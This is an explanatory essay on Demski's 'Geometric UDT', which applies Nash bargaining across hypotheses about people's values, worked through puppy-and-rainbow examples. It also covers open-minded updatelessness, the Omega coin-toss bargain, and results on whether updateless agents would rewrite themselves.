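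The same rule protects the paperclip self that shares a world with a lollipop self, where a unit of energy makes ten lollipops or one paperclip. If each acts alone, they make ten lollipops and one paperclip. A contract to make only lollipops would leave the paperclip self worse off than if it acted alone, so it keeps its paperclip. The average utility on the designer's scale is then 5.5 instead of 10, but Nash's rule does not depend on that scale.

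The rule does allow trades that benefit both sides. Suppose, changing Demski's numbers, that each world has one unit of resources. In puppy world a unit makes 90 puppies or 200 rainbows, and in rainbow world it makes 180 puppies or 100 rainbows. Each puppy is worth 1 to the puppy values and each rainbow is worth 1 to the rainbow values, whichever world it is in. The updateful policy again yields 100 rainbows and 90 puppies. Swapping production yields 200 rainbows and 180 puppies, for gains of 100 and 90 and a product of 9,000. Making only rainbows yields 300 of them but leaves the puppy values 90 below their starting point, so the machine swaps production instead.

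In puppy world, this means the machine fills the universe with rainbows while knowing that people there want puppies. Those people are better off only if they care about the 180 puppies in a world that may not exist. If objects in the other world count for a fraction n of those at home, the swap is worth 200n to the rainbow values and 180n to the puppy values, so it benefits them only if n is above one half. A machine that overestimated how nosy people's values were would make a bad trade on their behalf. An updateful self that found itself in puppy world would still want to break the contract, as in the lollipop case.

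Demski contrasts the machine's honest prior, which it uses to work out the updateful policy, with a "fair prior" that would justify the policy it ends up with. If a policy can't be improved for one hypothesis without making things worse for another, it maximises expected utility for some set of weights. In the nosy version without trade, let w be the weight on rainbows. Making rainbows everywhere is worth 200w, and making puppies everywhere is worth 180(1 − w). The value of matching the world is halfway between the two, so matching can be best only if they are equal, which requires w = 9/19, or about 47%. The machine therefore acts as if puppies were slightly more likely than rainbows, although its honest prior gives them even odds.

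How much the guarantee is worth depends on how well an updateful machine would learn. Suppose the machine could never tell the two worlds apart and the values were local. An updateful machine that maximised expected utility would always make rainbows, because 50 is more than 45, so the puppy values would start the bargain with a guarantee of zero. Demski also mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. Thompson sampling would give the puppy values a starting point of 45.

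### Better by your true values?

Demski's claim that you know his method is better by your true values, "whatever they are", is correct if the alternative is an updateful machine. The bargain can't leave any hypothesis on the list worse off than that machine would have left it. The claim was too strong as a case against making rainbows everywhere, and trade doesn't rescue it:

| People's true values | Updateful machine | Geometric UDT | Rainbows everywhere |
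|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows, no gains from trade | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Puppies, no gains from trade | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Rainbows, with gains from trade | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Puppies, with gains from trade | 90 | 180 | 0 |

With even odds and no trade, protecting the puppy values lowers expected utility by 5 units. The loss can be far larger when the protected values are unlikely. Suppose puppies had only a 1% chance of being what people value, and the rainbow values still gave puppy world as much weight as their own. Rainbows everywhere would then be worth 0.99 × 200 = 198, while matching would be worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 90 = 99.9. The rule would still require matching, because it excludes every policy that leaves the puppy values below their starting point, however improbable they are. Someone willing to lose 5 units for this protection might not be willing to lose 98.

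Demski suggests that one could defend his rule by treating uncertainty about values as Knightian, meaning that no single set of probabilities describes it, though he says this wasn't the argument he had been trying to make. A common rule for such cases is to make the worst outcome as good as possible. This worst-case rule favours matching, which guarantees 90, over rainbows everywhere, which guarantees nothing. But it would favour a mixture even more. If the machine made slightly fewer rainbows and slightly more puppies across the two worlds than matching does, it could guarantee about 94.7 under either hypothesis. The worst-case rule also depends on the scale of each utility function, whereas the bargain does not.

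### Where the product fails

Taken literally, the formula fails badly in Demski's first version of the example, where the values are local and ordinary updateless choice works well. Matching the world gives the rainbow values 100 and the puppy values 90, which are their starting points, so the gains are zero. Making puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world gives both nothing, so the gains are −100 and −90. Their product is 9,000, the highest of any policy. A commenter under *Geometric UDT* pointed out that two losses can multiply to a positive number. The remedy is to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below its starting point, as Nash's own rule does.

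Demski himself points out a defect that is harder to fix. Suppose that in the case with gains from trade, the machine also considers two other hypotheses, that people want as many bells as possible in every world and that they want as few as possible. The swap doesn't affect the number of bells, so its product is 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0. The updateful policy also scores zero, so the rule no longer ranks the swap above it, even though the swap would double the output of both puppies and rainbows and harm nobody. No other policy avoids this problem, because any gain under one bell hypothesis is an equal loss under the other.

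A single hypothesis with nothing to gain makes every product zero. One example is the hypothesis that people have local values that an updateful machine would already satisfy completely. We could fix the problem by leaving such a hypothesis out of the multiplication while still refusing to make it worse off. The swap would then go ahead. The fix works less well for the bells, because any trade that changed their number would harm one side or the other, so each side would in effect have a veto.

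Exact opposites are also likely to be common. Demski expects them whenever the hypotheses come from machine learning, and a prior that favours short descriptions would include them too. If the list contains the exact negative of every utility function on it, no policy can benefit one hypothesis without harming another. Demski tentatively suggests protecting only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes people's real values. Values outside the coalition could then lose everything again, and somebody would have to decide which ones to leave out.

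A second version of the formula uses the hypotheses' probabilities as exponents. This doesn't help with the bells, because zero to any positive power is still zero. It also requires excluding losses, because a negative number raised to a fractional power usually has no real value.

The same commenter worried that these weights would favour unlikely hypotheses whenever gains were below 1, but this seems misplaced because more probable values still count for more. A gain of 0.5 does become 0.54 when raised to the power 0.9 and 0.93 when raised to the power 0.1. But the choice between policies depends on the proportional change in each factor. Doubling a gain of any size multiplies the product by 1.87 if the hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 and by only 1.07 if it has a probability of 0.1.

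### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski offers his formula as a model of an earlier idea from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, July 2023). That paper is about agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of every relevant possibility. Its example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her policy. Alice gets 0 if the other driver swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor will swerve if her policy is to drive straight whatever happens, so this seems to be her best policy.

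Then Alice sees the other driver coming straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve. If she had given such drivers a probability c from the beginning, driving on would have been worth −10c and swerving −1, so she should have planned to swerve if c was above one-tenth. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that she should have considered the two kinds of driver equally likely, driving on was worth −5, so she swerves.

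Alice corrects her prior because it left out the possibility of a reckless driver, and she remains updateless with the corrected prior. In ordinary updating, she would instead raise the probability of a reckless driver because one seems to be approaching. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

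Open-mindedness can make an agent exploitable. An ordinary predictor can foresee that if he drives straight at Alice, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve. He therefore drives straight, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its corrected prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They consider an agent that returns to its old plan whenever changing it would make the agent exploitable, but they prefer one that sometimes gets exploited, because the first will crash into a driver who really is reckless. They don't settle whether agents should also be open-minded about their values.

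In an August 2024 essay, Demski took up the idea and argued that updateless agents can fail to learn. Suppose an agent assigns half its prior probability to a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward agents for having an updateful policy. To earn that reward, the agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even after it has seen that there are no lizards. A broad prior contains many such worlds, and Demski wasn't confident that their effects would all cancel out. This problem with beliefs resembles the one nosy values cause with preferences, since in both cases a possibility the agent has ruled out still controls what it does. The puppies and rainbows example came out of the same debate. cousin_it had argued that an ordinary updateless agent learns what it needs to know, which the version with local values supports, and Demski answered with the nosy version.

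The essay also contained an early sketch of the bargain. Omega visits you five times and asks for $100 on each visit, always on the strength of the same coin toss, and you start with $500. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for each time you would have agreed. Demski multiplied the final amounts of money in the two branches, with a disagreement point of $0:

| Times you pay | Money if you lost the toss | Money if you won it | Product |
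|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice, whereas an ordinary updateless agent that valued every dollar equally would pay all five times. Under the disagreement point that Demski adopted a year later, the best policy would be never to pay. An updateful agent never pays, so each branch would be guaranteed $500, and any payment would leave the losing branch with less than that.

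Whether a machine that follows *Geometric UDT* pays Omega therefore depends on who the parties to the bargain are. If they are the two results of the toss, the machine refuses. If they are sets of values that each give the coin an even chance, each gains $4,950 on average from paying $100 for a chance of $10,000, so the machine pays. To protect losing values without also protecting losing coin tosses, the designer must separate facts about values from other facts, as the first remedy also required.

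### Would the machine keep such a policy?

An agent that updates on its values has a reason to rewrite itself before it learns them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove several results in *Understanding Trust* about when updateless agents have no such reason. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them.

The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues concerns an updateless agent that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. For every policy that involves rewriting, another then produces the same behaviour without it and is just as good, so rewriting can never be strictly better. The proof is short, but they find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles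 everything and the earlier agent never has to trust a later decision. A powerful agent couldn't work out its response to every possible observation in advance.

They therefore also consider an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, like the one that took $10 when it could have had $20. The second theorem assumes the agent has no such problems, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". A third theorem replaces this assumption with more detailed conditions. Each rewrite may change only one later choice, and the agent must be able to estimate the value of that choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present all these results as preliminary sketches.

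The theorems cover agents that maximise expected utility by one fixed prior, which Demski's bargaining machine doesn't do. In the nosy case without trade, the machine would prefer to rewrite itself if it judged the change by its honest prior, since rainbows everywhere are worth 100 and matching is worth 95. If it used its own bargaining rule, it would refuse, because rainbows everywhere would leave the puppy values with less than their guarantee. The short proof of the first theorem still works under the bargaining rule, because it needs only a score that depends on behaviour alone. The product of the gains is such a score as long as the world is fair under every hypothesis and the disagreement point stays fixed.

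Open-minded agents are harder to cover, because they change their priors after they have begun to act. Macé and colleagues list three reasons an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take too much computation. Other agents may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make the agent's commitments more effective. The agent may also expect staying open-minded to lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. L. A. Paul's would-be parent could have the third reason, if she dislikes what she might come to want. The program waiting for its coin toss has no present preferences to protect, so it could have only the first two.
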